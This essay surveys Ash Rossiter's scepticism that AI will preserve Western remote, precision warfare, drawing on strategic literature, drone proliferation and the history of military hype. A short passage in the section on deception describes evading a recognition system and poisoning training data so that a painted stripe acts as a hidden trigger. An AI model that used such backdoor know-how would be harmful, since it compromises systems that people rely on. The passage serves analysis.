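# Ash Rossiter on AI-Enabled Remote Warfare and the Western Way of War

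## Remote warfare and the Western aversion to casualties

In recent decades Western states have increasingly fought from a distance, using guided weapons and uncrewed aircraft. In *AI-enabled remote warfare*, Ash Rossiter (2021) is sceptical that artificial intelligence (AI) can keep this way of fighting effective. He reports that military experts and technology enthusiasts in the West believe AI extends the Western way of war, and argues that the assumptions behind this view are weaker than they think. Short summaries sometimes wrongly attribute the view to Rossiter himself.

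Rossiter argues that precise weapons and uncrewed aircraft gave Western forces an edge, which is wearing away because rivals have acquired some precision weapons and developed countermeasures such as jamming and air defence. In his view, optimists who expect AI to restore the edge soon often overstate what it will do in the near term, play down long-standing technical problems and overlook the weaknesses that come with relying on it. He is more tentative about the longer term. AI might favour large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or weapons that choose their own targets, and either would work against the Western model. He finds it "far from clear" that AI will entrench remote warfare, but he does not predict that AI will end it.

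Rossiter is an associate professor at Rabdan Academy in Abu Dhabi. The academy's profile, *Dr. Ashley Andrew Rossiter*, lists articles on laser weapons, ground robots and militant groups' drones, and a 2024 book with Peter Layton, *Warfare in the Robotics Age*. The journal *International Politics* published *AI-enabled remote warfare* (2023) online on 21 July 2021 and in print in August 2023. Catalogues may therefore date the article to 2023, but Rossiter wrote it before Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine began, so it cannot be commenting on that war.

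### What counts as remote warfare

In the AI article, Rossiter uses "remote warfare" narrowly, to mean delivering lethal force from ever greater distances using precision strike and related tools, above all uncrewed aircraft. Precision strike means finding a chosen target and hitting it with a guided weapon, so that fewer weapons are needed.

Other scholars use the term much more broadly. Biegon and Watts (2022), in *Remote Warfare and the Retooling of American Primacy*, define it as a strategy that puts physical and political distance between a state and the places where it uses force. Drones can create this distance, but so can special forces, private military companies and programmes to train and equip foreign armies. This broader definition owes much to British researchers and campaigners. According to *Remote warfare – Buzzword or Buzzkill?* (Biegon, Rauta and Watts, 2021), Paul Rogers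 argued in 2013 that failure in Iraq had pushed Western governments towards drones, contractors and special forces, all of which kept regular troops out of frontline fighting. The Oxford Research Group, a London think tank, then built a research programme on the idea.

It helps to try both definitions on actual cases. Take a strike by an MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that the American, British and French air forces fly by remote control, with the crew sitting on another continent. This is remote warfare on any definition. The crew are out of the enemy's reach, the missile is guided, and no Western infantry need go near the place. (The Reaper is not an autonomous weapon, incidentally. As Biegon and colleagues point out, its operators can exercise a good deal of judgement over the use of force.)

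The battle for Raqqa, a Syrian city that the Islamic State held until 2017, is harder to classify. Demmers and Gould write in *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, a chapter published by E-International Relations, that American, British and French forces delivered more than 40,000 air and artillery strikes over four months, and that their local allies, the Syrian Democratic Forces, called in those strikes. The narrow definition counts the guided bombs as remote warfare but not the Syrian fighters, although the fighters directed the strikes and suffered many of the deaths. Under the wide definition, the fighters are the clearest part of the case because their presence kept Western infantry out of the city.

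Rossiter (2021) uses a wider sense of remote warfare in *Changing Participation in War*, describing it as a Western preference for acting "at a distance with minimal cost in blood" and treating handing the fighting to somebody else as one way of doing this. He puts drones and militias in the same category, as surrogates for a state's own soldiers. The narrow usage in the AI article therefore seems chosen to suit a question about technology, and is probably not his considered definition of remote warfare.

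### The Western warfare paradigm

The "Western warfare paradigm" of Rossiter's title is the shared Western model of how to fight a war. He contrasts it with relying on mass instead of precision and with the widespread use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The paradigm therefore involves using precise force from a distance and, it seems, having a person decide on the target. Rossiter cites background works by Martin Shaw, Christopher Coker and Olivier Schmitt, though they do not all describe the same thing.

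Shaw gives the darkest account of this aversion to casualties. Rossiter cites Shaw's 2005 book *The New Western Way of War*, but Shaw (2004) had already made the argument in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*. Shaw says that televised deaths have been the main political danger of going to war since Vietnam, and that Western governments respond by moving the physical risk onto other people. They bomb from high altitude, leave as much of the ground fighting as possible to local allies, and manage news of civilian deaths. Shaw's rounded estimates of the dead in four wars show the result.

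| War | Western troops killed by the enemy | Enemy fighters killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 |

Shaw admits that the figures for everyone except Western troops are unreliable, but the gap in deaths is too wide for better counting to close. He argues that planners know bombing from a safe height will produce errors, and that they accept the resulting civilian deaths to keep aircrews safe. He does not accuse Western forces of indiscriminate slaughter, since they probably killed more fighters than civilians, and far fewer civilians than in Vietnam or Korea. In the first three months in Afghanistan, the enemy killed one American official, while even a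 conservative estimate of civilians killed by the bombing starts at 1,000. The philosopher Michael Walzer had written that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. Shaw thinks that Western forces in these wars accepted far less risk than one could ask of them.

In its introduction, *Whose Life Is Worth More?* criticizes Shaw for treating the aversion to sacrifice as more or less fixed, when the weight a state gives to its soldiers' lives can change, sometimes within a single deployment. This weakness bears on Rossiter's question. All of Shaw's wars were wars of choice against much weaker opponents, and a Western state fighting for its survival might tolerate losses it would never have accepted over Kosovo.

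Coker, in *Humane Warfare*, gives Western governments more credit. He describes a real, if perhaps unrealistic, attempt to make war less cruel for the enemy as well as for their own side. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Americans expected to lose up to 10,000 people and lost 270, some of them in accidents. Near the end, a group of Iraqi soldiers tried to surrender to a remote-controlled aircraft. But Coker concluded that the attempt would not last, because non-Western societies would make sure it failed. Rossiter makes a similar but more technical point about rivals and their countermeasures.

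Rossiter's phrase "Western warfare paradigm" does not seem to come from Schmitt, though the wording is close, and the concept is certainly not Schmitt's. In *Wartime Paradigms and the Future of Western Military Power*, Schmitt (2020) introduced the term "wartime paradigm", which concerns time. He argues that since the Cold War, Western forces have optimised for speed and treated war as the management of risks. According to Pappalardo's review of the paper, Schmitt wants forces facing dense air defences to relearn patience, for instance by baiting the defenders into firing expensive missiles and then waiting for an opening. One could accept all of this without holding any view about distance or precision. Rossiter also uses "paradigm" in more than one sense. In *Changing Participation in War*, the "traditional Western paradigm" is something older, a clash between the regular armies of states.

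### Distance, precision and casualties

Discussions of remote warfare tend to conflate distance, precision and the wish to keep one's own soldiers alive, but each can easily occur without the others. Second World War bombers flew hundreds of miles and often missed their targets by a wide margin. A sniper is precise at a few hundred metres. A government can spare its soldiers without long range or guided weapons by paying a militia to fight or giving its troops better armour.

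Aversion to casualties is best understood as the motive for remote warfare. "America now is not willing to take casualties," Henry Kissinger said in 1999, in a remark quoted at the head of Kaempf's chapter in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*. Distance keeps soldiers out of danger, while precision limits civilian deaths and so makes strikes from afar easier to defend at home. Precision does not always succeed in this, and bombing can destroy a city even when every bomb hits its target. Demmers and Gould report that the bombing destroyed almost 80 percent of Raqqa. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars listed more than 1,600 civilians whom coalition strikes had reportedly killed, and the coalition acknowledged 159 of them.

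The distinction matters because AI could improve one of these things and harm another. Better target recognition would add precision without adding distance. Large numbers of cheap robots might spare soldiers but reduce precision. Western governments would then still be protecting their soldiers, which they seem to care about most, but the paradigm Rossiter describes would have ended.

### The case for a wider definition

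In *Remote Warfare: A Debate Worth the Buzz?*, Biegon, Rauta and Watts (2021) place Rossiter's article in the literature on weapons technology. Their general complaint about that literature, set out in their longer article, is that it is often unclear whether the object of study is the drone itself, the people who operate it, or its effects on the law and the costs of war.

The cases that Demmers and Gould collect raise a more political objection. In 2015 the Dutch parliament approved non-lethal aid to militias in Syria, on condition that it went only to moderate groups that respected humanitarian law. Three years later the newspaper *Trouw* revealed that the government had given more than 22 militias pick-up trucks, laptops and uniforms worth €25 million, that some of this had been used for lethal purposes, and that the foreign ministry was well aware that a number of the groups abused human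 rights. The ministry responded by labelling the programme classified. No definition based on range and accuracy will cover a case like this, in which Dutch soldiers stayed at home while other people fought, and parliament could not find out what it had paid for.

This objection is serious for any general theory of remote warfare that considers only weapons, but less serious for Rossiter, because he is asking about AI. AI can change how a sensor picks out a target and how a weapon reaches it, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a militia keeps its promises. The wide definition would also nearly settle his question in advance. A state that lost its whole lead in precision weapons could still pay others to fight, so remote warfare would survive whatever effect AI had. Biegon and colleagues themselves warn against widening the term without end, and ask what property autonomous weapons could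 share with military aid to partners. Both keep a state's own soldiers away from the fighting, but armour plate and diplomacy do something similar and are not called remote warfare. With the narrow definition, Rossiter at least makes a claim that could turn out to be false.

Rossiter leaves one alternative unexamined. If AI disappoints, Western governments may rely more on partners and special forces. Biegon and Watts see the United States combining its tools this way. They argue that remote warfare has helped to maintain American primacy, and that competition with China has encouraged its more technological forms. Rossiter, who cites their article, writes of diminishing returns. Both views can be right if returns are diminishing only for the weapons and the other tools still work.

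### Low risk and the readiness to use force

Demmers and Gould also predict that remote warfare will make democracies more prone to war. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that people who must bear the burdens of a war themselves will be slow to start one, and remote warfare spares Western publics most of those burdens. At the same time, Demmers and Gould expect that the violence will become so distant and look so clean that people will stop caring about it and even stop calling it war. They call this the "remote warfare paradox".

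Their best evidence is Libya in 2011. American law requires the president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. White House lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because no American troops were on the ground or at serious risk of being killed or wounded. The safety of American forces had become a legal reason to continue without a vote. Libya is a strong example of the mechanism, but it cannot show that democracies in general now fight more often than they otherwise would, and a forecast needs evidence that they do.

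Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, has tested something close to the forecast. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) draws on experimental war games with national security professionals, surveys of experts and the public about drones, and historical cases and archives, as Dizikes (2025) describes in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. He found that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders are willing to use force, but that the incidents which follow often do not escalate, because a state is less likely to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a pilot. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely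 have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone. Rossiter had likewise observed in *Changing Participation in War* that the loss of a drone does not provoke the public response that a dead or captured pilot does.

Lin-Greenberg agrees with Demmers and Gould on the main point. He too warns of a "moral hazard", in which leaders use force more often because it seems to carry little risk. His findings count against a different fear, that drones would drag states into ever larger wars. They also come mostly from crises between states that stop short of war, such as drone incidents that both governments agree to ignore. Demmers and Gould are concerned with long bombing campaigns against opponents with little means of hitting back, so his findings cannot be used to judge the harm to civilians in places such as Raqqa.

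Lin-Greenberg's evidence suggests that the effect is not limited to democracies. Dizikes opens with the drones that Russia, whose government has little to fear from voters, has been flying into NATO territory. The reluctance of citizens that Kant described may be only part of the explanation, since any government finds it easier to lose a machine than a pilot. Lin-Greenberg leaves open how far this applies to weapons that need no operator. Bode and Huelss argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, another chapter for E-International Relations, that distance from the brutality of war makes such weapons attractive to casualty-averse states, including the United States.

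## Why AI was expected to restore a fading military advantage

The optimists' case, as Rossiter reports it, has three premises:

1. Precision strike from a distance gave Western forces an advantage over their opponents.
2. Rivals' own precision weapons and countermeasures are eroding that advantage.
3. AI, properly used, will soon restore it.

If these claims about AI are true, Western governments can go on fighting from a distance much as before. In one note, Rossiter records an impression he formed at defence industry events, so some of the optimism he has in mind may never have been published. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress created, made an official version of the case. Rossiter cites its 2021 final report, but the citation alone does not show that its members are "AI boosters" in his sense.

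### The Second Offset

The advantage began as an answer to Soviet tanks. NATO could not match the Soviet army in numbers, so in the 1950s the United States made up the difference with a much larger nuclear arsenal. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity, which made the nuclear threat less useful. The Pentagon turned to smaller numbers of very capable conventional weapons, an approach now known as the Second Offset. Rossiter's notes quote Rebecca Grant's history of it, *The Second Offset* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2016). William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1978 that the aim was for American forces to see every valuable target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit.

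In the Assault Breaker programme, for example, an airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front, a control network would pass on their positions, and a missile would fly to the area and release small guided munitions to attack the vehicles. By the end of 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the idea could work. Soviet theorists called such a combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a better name than "precision weapon" because it covers the sensors and the network as well as the munitions.

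The war with the Soviet Union never came, and the first big trial was against Iraq in 1991. According to Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, the F-117 stealth aircraft flew two percent of the sorties and struck 40 percent of the strategic targets. But fewer than eight percent of the munitions in that air campaign were guided, compared with over 60 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

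After 2001 the United States began hunting individual people with the same combination of sensors, networks and guided weapons that had been conceived to stop armoured divisions. A missile fired from a Reaper drone over Pakistan travels only a short distance, but Watts still counts the strike as long-range because the crew sits in Nevada and depends on a satellite link.

The advantage was real, but Western forces gained it against opponents who could do little to counter it. Watts observed that, as late as 2013, the US military had not faced an enemy with even short-range guided rockets and mortars. An early warning came in 1991, when Iraq fired modified Scud missiles from mobile launchers. Coalition aircraft almost never managed to destroy the launchers, even when a launch had just revealed their position to a nearby aircrew.

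### How a remote strike can fail

Suppose a Reaper crew is hunting a militant commander who travels by truck. Somebody has to find the truck, identify the man inside, track him until a strike is possible, decide to attack, hit the truck, and assess whether the attack worked. This example, which is not Rossiter's, shows why the countermeasures he mentions matter.

The commander can defeat the search by staying under trees or in a tunnel, and can confuse identification by changing vehicles or sending out a decoy. Tracking requires a slow aircraft to stay within sight for hours, which is easy over Yemen but likely to get it shot down near a modern air defence battery. The decision depends on video and orders sent by satellite, so a jammer that drowns out the signal leaves the crew blind. During the attack, jamming can throw off a bomb that steers by satellite navigation, and smoke or cloud can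 hide the laser spot that guides another kind. If the drone is lost, nobody can see whether the commander is dead, and the whole process may have to start again.

Every step has to work, so a small drop in the reliability of each one greatly reduces the strike's chance of success. To use invented figures, if each of the six steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the strike succeeds about 74 percent of the time. If countermeasures cut each step to 80 percent, the strike succeeds about 26 percent of the time. An opponent can do this without a Reaper of his own, and he can put all his effort into whichever step is easiest to disrupt.

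### What rivals have acquired

In *Weapons* (2011), which Rossiter cites, Mahnken forecast that the American edge would erode as other states and armed groups acquired precision weapons and countermeasures. For a while this looked premature. Two years later, Watts found that long-range precision strike was still virtually an American monopoly, two decades after many experts had expected it to spread. Most states had no need to hit moving targets on the other side of the world, and getting sensors, weapons and networks to work together under fire had proved extremely hard.

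An airfield does not move, so a rival can attack it with little finding or tracking. The rival needs only an accurate weapon with enough range, and such weapons were getting cheap. Watts describes a guidance kit for artillery shells, with a target price under $3,000, that would reduce the typical miss at 30 kilometres from 260 metres to 30. The defence analyst Robert Martinage made a similar point about the vulnerability of bases in an interview with Small Wars Journal, saying that rivals had studied how the United States projects power and built strike networks to exploit its weaknesses. This is why what Rossiter calls partial adoption can do so much damage, since even a rival that cannot track down a truck can hit the runways that American aircraft need.

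Drones had begun to spread before Rossiter's article appeared. NDU Press (2020) counted more than 80 Islamic State drone attacks since October 2016, and pointed to Iran's strike on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq in 2019. In an April 2026 brief for the Egmont Institute, Delina Goxho wrote that the Western monopoly was over. Sudan's army has Iranian and Turkish drones, and its opponents in the civil war have Chinese-made ones. There were 484 drone strikes in African conflicts in 2024, across thirteen countries. In Burkina Faso, jihadists have dropped explosives packed in plastic water bottles from small racing-style drones.

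Goxho's most telling case for Rossiter's argument is the Gulf. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026, Iran sent over a thousand drones at the United Arab Emirates in the first week of March. Air defences among the best in the world shot most of them down, but a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a drone about $50,000. On 10 March, a drone that got through led the operator to shut the country's largest oil refinery. Goxho writes that Western remote warfare had rested on the assumption that the threat travelled in only one direction.

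The African cases are weaker evidence that the Western advantage has shrunk. A government that bombs rebels with Turkish drones has a capability the West once had nearly to itself, but this does not stop a Western drone from finding its target. Sudan mostly shows that the technology is for sale. Showing that the advantage has shrunk requires evidence that opponents can shoot down or jam Western aircraft, or hit the bases they fly from. The Gulf war is evidence that they can hit the bases.

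### What AI is supposed to repair

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report, describes the existing process as a sequence in which a sensor collects data and a series of people pass it along until it reaches a weapon. The commission expects AI to automate some of the intermediate stages, and later to replace the sequence with a web in which many sensors send data to many weapons at once.

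Optimists see a use for AI at nearly every step of the hunt for the truck. Finding it means watching video, and American drones were recording far more than analysts could look at. Software can process hours of footage without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the memo that set up Project Maven to deal with the backlog. Suchman (2022) recounts in *Imaginaries of omniscience* that the first task was to label vehicles, buildings, people and other objects in drone footage so that software could learn to identify them by itself.

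Work later made a moral argument about identifying targets, as the commission's vice-chair. He cited a study of nearly a thousand engagements in Afghanistan in which, he said, misidentification accounted for half the cases where American forces hit a non-combatant or another forbidden target. Humans made all of those mistakes, and Work argued that if AI might do better, the military has a duty to find out. This is a reasonable case for research, and Work himself called the idea a hypothesis still "to be proven". But the study cannot show that software would make fewer mistakes, because humans made all the identifications in it. Even perfect identification would have prevented only half of the bad strikes. Suchman adds an older objection, that a weapon can hit exactly the person its operator chooses without that person being a legitimate target.

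AI has most to offer when the satellite link fails. A drone that can recognise its target can keep following it after a jammer has cut off the crew, and a bomb that can match what its camera sees to a stored image depends less on satellite navigation. Rossiter cites the Israeli manufacturer Rafael, which in 2019 announced automatic target recognition for one of its guided bombs. For short-range attacks, optical fibre offers an alternative to AI. Goxho describes small drones, first proven in Ukraine and now used by rebels in Mali, that trail a fibre back to the operator and are practically immune to jamming.

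The optimists draw on John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became an influential theorist, for their account of the decision itself. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Orienting means using training and experience to interpret the observations. A pilot who completes the loop faster leaves his opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed. Rossiter's notes credit Boyd with much of the intellectual foundation for the military emphasis on speed.

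Suchman shows that Boyd's own diagram of the loop was more complicated than the circle of four equal stages people often draw. The circle makes it look as though faster computers must help. Boyd emphasized orientation most, and thought action should often follow from it without a separate decision. Work understood this. He wanted AI to make the commander's picture of events more accurate, and guaranteed that the tools would be right more often than people struggling with a "tsunami of data". Acting faster on a false picture only makes a commander go wrong sooner, so Work's claim is stronger than one about speed and harder to support.

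Assessment receives the least attention, though software that compares images could in principle do some of it. The invented figures from earlier also suggest a limit to what the whole programme can achieve. If every step has an 80 percent chance of success, raising identification alone to 99 percent lifts the strike's overall chance from 26 percent to about 32. AI would have to improve the steps that the enemy is disrupting, and software cannot stop a missile battery from shooting down a Reaper.

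### Whether rivals would gain as much

Even if AI does everything the optimists hope, it would not necessarily restore a fading military advantage, because an advantage is a difference between two sides. If one air force completes Boyd's loop in ten minutes and its enemy takes twenty, and AI halves both times, the faster side's head start falls from ten minutes to five. The argument therefore also has to assume that rivals will gain less from AI, both in their own strikes and in their countermeasures.

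The commission gives some reasons to doubt this. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, another chapter of the same report, says that military powers large and small are pursuing autonomous weapons, and that AI algorithms are hard to contain because they are often open-source, have civilian uses and are easy to pass on. Elsewhere NSCAI tells military planners to assume that everyone will have AI. It mainly warns that the United States will be at a disadvantage if it fails to adopt the technology. This argument for keeping up would hold even if every country gained equally, so it gives no reason to expect a return to the lopsided victory of 1991.

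In a later book, *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, Rossiter and Layton (2024) ask how long the first country to field a new weapon can expect to stay ahead. American soldiers once "owned the night" because they had night-vision goggles and their enemies did not, but the goggles soon spread to every battlefield. Latecomers can even have an advantage, because they can copy designs that others paid to develop and have fewer established interests defending the old equipment. States that cannot get the new weapon may invest in jamming or cyberattack instead.

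But the optimists' best defence, which comes from the same book, is that technologies spread slowly when they are expensive or when armed forces must reorganise to use them. The Soviet navy struggled for years with aircraft carriers, and Rossiter and Layton expect advanced military robots to place heavy demands on the forces that adopt them. Even a short lead can matter, as the American nuclear monopoly did. The commission attributes the advantage to data, networks and methods of fighting as well as to algorithms, and the first three are much harder to copy.

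AI's effect on the West's military advantage probably differs from one part of a strike to another. Rivals failed for twenty years after 1991 to copy the kind of network that fuses satellites, aircraft and missiles across an ocean, and AI could well extend that lead. But software that lets a single drone fly through jamming spreads quickly. Goxho cites a United Nations report that the Islamic State's West African branch has been assembling drones from imported parts, with the help of offline AI tools for evading detection and jamming. If a jihadist group in the Sahel can already get this benefit, China and Russia certainly can. Since an opponent needs to break only one step of a strike, this cheap software could offset much of what the expensive network gains.

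### Ferguson's cultural explanation

In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson (2025) argues that Western faith in uncrewed war reflects cultural bias more than the demands of modern warfare. Ferguson, a US Army major and doctoral student in history, compares the United States to ancient Athens, whose navy won so many easy victories that its citizens could not imagine needing to fight any other way. American newspapers wrote of "push-button warfare" in the late 1940s, shortly before the army was fighting from foxholes in Korea. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 it still had 1.28 million people on active duty and far fewer robots. Ferguson expects that once two sides have similar technology, or effective countermeasures, they will again need large numbers of people to hold ground.

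The comparison with Athens helps explain why the premise about rivals so easily goes unstated. Officers who have spent their careers fighting enemies without air defences may find it hard to imagine an equal opponent. But the comparison is a limited objection to the optimists, because a belief can have cultural roots and still be true. Ferguson calls uncrewed weapons a poor excuse for cutting the number of soldiers, but he does not call them futile. He also concedes that "The West is not alone." Russia has been training thousands of drone operators, and in 2024 its manufacturer Kalashnikov unveiled an autonomous attack drone that it advertised as jam-proof. Armies with very different traditions are buying the same machines, which suggests that they have ordinary military reasons for wanting them. By Ferguson's own figures, the Americans missed their recruiting goals by 41,000 people in 2023,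 and a shortage of soldiers gives generals of any culture a reason to want robots.

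## Rossiter's near-term doubt: technical limits and new weaknesses

Rossiter's first objection is that optimists exaggerate AI's near-term effects. He also argues that they neglect technical problems and overlook new weaknesses. If AI delivers what the optimists expect, the first objection will no longer apply, but the one about new weaknesses will become stronger, because an enemy gains more from attacking software that its opponent depends on.

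The AI article cites work on fooling AI systems, "poisoned" data, Russian jamming, and the security of satellites and undersea cables. These are probably the kinds of weaknesses Rossiter means, though examples from other writers show more clearly how such weaknesses arise.

### Targets the software has not seen

Image-recognition software learns from pictures that people have labelled. It adjusts itself until its labels match theirs, using any patterns in the pictures that help. If every picture of a missile shows it from the side, the software may be poor at recognising missiles from other angles.

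In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), the Stanford scholar Herb Lin describes a failure of this sort in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for labelling drone footage. Engineers trained an experimental recogniser on data from one sensor looking at a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. It worked about 25 percent of the time and assigned 90 percent confidence to its wrong answers.

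A recogniser's false confidence is arguably worse than its errors. An operator who knows that it is unreliable can check its work, but one who sees ten alerts marked "90 percent" will expect nine of them to be right. Operators who checked only the low-confidence alerts would miss the mistakes marked with high confidence.

Lin does not date the test, and image recognition has improved much since Maven began in 2017, so the 25 percent figure doesn't show how well current systems perform. The mismatch between training data and war is harder to fix, because an army has many pictures of its own exercises but very few of an enemy's newest launcher under its latest camouflage. More data will narrow this gap, but the enemy has a strong reason to widen it again.

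Even a very accurate recogniser can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which ten are missile launchers. It finds all ten and mislabels only one percent of the rest as launchers. It will then flag about 110 vehicles, of which about 100 will not be launchers. The software is still useful to an analyst, who can check 110 vehicles instead of 10,000, but a commander who fired at everything it flagged would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

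In a note, Rossiter calls the air the least complex environment for machines. Aircraft do not face ditches, doorways or rubble. But he adds that large numbers of small, cheap drones may make the air extremely congested, a point he credits to James Rogers, later a co-editor of *Rethinking Remote Warfare*. Software that once had only to keep an aircraft flying would then also have to avoid collisions and tell friendly drones from hostile ones. The simplicity of the air also helps only with flying, because a drone hunting a truck still has to interpret what is on the ground.

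### Deception, corrupted data and broken links

Lin also describes a military system for guarding a perimeter, which engineers had trained on how people walk and move. A squad of marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree, or somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet. A human sentry would presumably have noticed them. The marines only had to move in ways the system's training had not covered, and did not need to jam anything or know how the software worked.

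An enemy can also interfere earlier, by corrupting the data the software learns from. For example, hostile agents could slip into a training set thousands of pictures of launchers with a certain painted stripe, all labelled "lorry". The software would still perform well in every ordinary test, but if the enemy painted the stripe on its real launchers in wartime, the software would mistake them for lorries. This is harder to guard against than a decoy, because the flaw is already in the software and nothing looks wrong until the stripe appears.

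Dependence on communication links and computing power is a more familiar problem. If the software runs in a distant data centre, the drone's video must reach it by satellite and cable, and an enemy can attack either. Running the software on the drone avoids this, but the onboard computer must be small and use little power, and the enemy may recover it from a wreck and study it.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the research institute RAND, Burdette (2026) recommends using AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how, so that they can carry on when they lose contact with headquarters. Mission command and cyber resilience are sensible precautions for a force that expects to lose its communications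 links. The advice on deception implies that rivals' AI has weaknesses too. Rossiter's point therefore counts against the West only to the extent that Western forces rely on AI more than their opponents do, or have more to lose when it fails. Both seem likely for a force that fights from another continent.

### How hype arises and what it does

In *Hyping emerging military technology* (2023), Rossiter examined why experts keep getting the timing wrong. The paper defines hype as excessive expectations about the near-term impact of emerging technologies. He complains that scholars had occasionally noticed hype but had hardly tried to explain it or to study how it affects states' choices about which weapons to develop.

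In their book, Rossiter and Layton trace much of the uncertainty to the dealings between designers, the armed forces and policymakers, who want different things. A designer may understate the technical hurdles, and the people deciding whether to fund the technology cannot easily tell how ready it is. International rivalry makes this worse because, in tense periods, governments fear that refusing even an outlandish project could let the other side win. On this reasoning, a government can rationally fund a weapon it doubts if it is afraid enough that a rival's version might work.

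Buyers risk giving up proven tools too early for technology that is still mostly a promise. But Rossiter and Layton do not think hype is always bad. It can attract funding when an invention would otherwise be abandoned, and some technologies have surely benefited. Others, such as supersonic air travel, were funded but still faded away.

The book also describes how armed forces accept a new technology more readily when its advocates present it as an improvement to what they already do. In 1921 the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet proposed an air arm that would support the army and navy. Six years later he admitted that he had toned down his real ideas to avoid offending powerful people. Rossiter and Layton do not connect this story to the AI article, but it seems relevant. The promise that AI will preserve the Western way of war may well be true, but it should be checked carefully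 because Western generals would like to believe it.

People can usually tell that expectations were excessive only afterwards, so calling something hype in advance assumes what has yet to be shown. Sceptics can get carried away too. Wood (2024), in *Regulating autonomous and AI-enabled weapon systems*, accuses critics of military AI of exaggerating its powers when they want to frighten people and understating them when they want to dismiss it.

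### The case of laser weapons

Rossiter's best evidence that hype can mislead a military for decades comes from an earlier article, *High-Energy Laser Weapons* (Rossiter 2018), which follows American attempts since the early 1960s to build lasers that destroy targets. Lasers are attractive as weapons because their beams travel at the speed of light and can concentrate energy on a small, distant spot. By 1962 a US Army general was writing of lasers as perhaps the biggest weapons breakthrough since the atomic bomb.

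Designers then struggled to produce enough power and get a good beam through the atmosphere. Fear of the Soviet Union helped sustain funding. In the late 1980s the Pentagon repeatedly warned of a "laser gap", although Soviet scientists never got beyond an early prototype. American spending on these weapons peaked in 1989 and fell quickly once it became clear how slow Soviet progress was.

The most expensive disappointment was the Airborne Laser, which the US Air Force began in the mid-1990s. The aircraft was meant to fly at about 12,000 metres and burst the fuel tanks of ballistic missiles hundreds of kilometres away. In 1997 the secretary of the air force, Sheila Widnall, suggested that it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. It later succeeded in a test against a missile in flight, which showed that the physics worked. The main problem was the aircraft's vulnerability. Only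 a Boeing 747 could carry the laser, and the beam was so weak that the slow airliner would have had to circle inside enemy airspace, very close to the launch sites. The Pentagon had spent $5 billion by the time it cancelled the programme in 2012.

Meanwhile, weak lasers had been a great success. By the end of the 1960s the United States had bombs that could home in on the reflection of a laser beam, and these became a central part of the Second Offset. The laser changed war, and helped create the remote warfare that Rossiter writes about, by marking targets for other weapons to destroy. The history fits what Rossiter and Layton call Amara's law, after the technologist Roy Amara: people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

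Although Rossiter warned against laser hype, by 2018 he thought that smaller laser weapons, for shooting down drones and mortar rounds, were probably mature enough that armed forces would soon field them more widely. Lin writes in 2026 that the United States has yet to deploy any such weapon in fully operational status. If that is right, Rossiter was somewhat too hopeful about the timing.

Rossiter identifies the most important limit of the comparison between lasers and AI. Powerful lasers had few civilian customers, so they depended on military enthusiasm and budgets. Companies develop AI mainly for the civilian market, so it would keep improving even if every army lost interest. A fifty-year stall is therefore much less likely for AI.

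### Lin on American optimism

Lin reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of weapons. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before cancelling it in 2021. The gun wore out its barrels and needed more electricity than ships could easily supply. In 1966 the secretary of the army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a missile defence system. The effort eventually produced a single site, which opened in 1975 and closed within months.

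Rossiter concentrates on institutions and rivalry, while Lin spends more time on psychology. People hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence, asking whether they must believe it rather than whether they can. Military culture adds a "can-do" spirit that helps soldiers in battle but hinders them in judging engineering schedules. The army's Future Combat Systems programme, an attempt to link vehicles, robots and sensors in one network, cost at least $19 billion before it was cancelled. A RAND study found that its managers had felt they needed to stay positive to keep people motivated.

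Some managers exaggerate on purpose to protect their budgets. Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell this from honest self-deception, and that the effects may be the same. Lin recommends both independent review, which can correct an honest mistake, and a rule that releases money only after successful tests, which works better on managers who are defending a budget.

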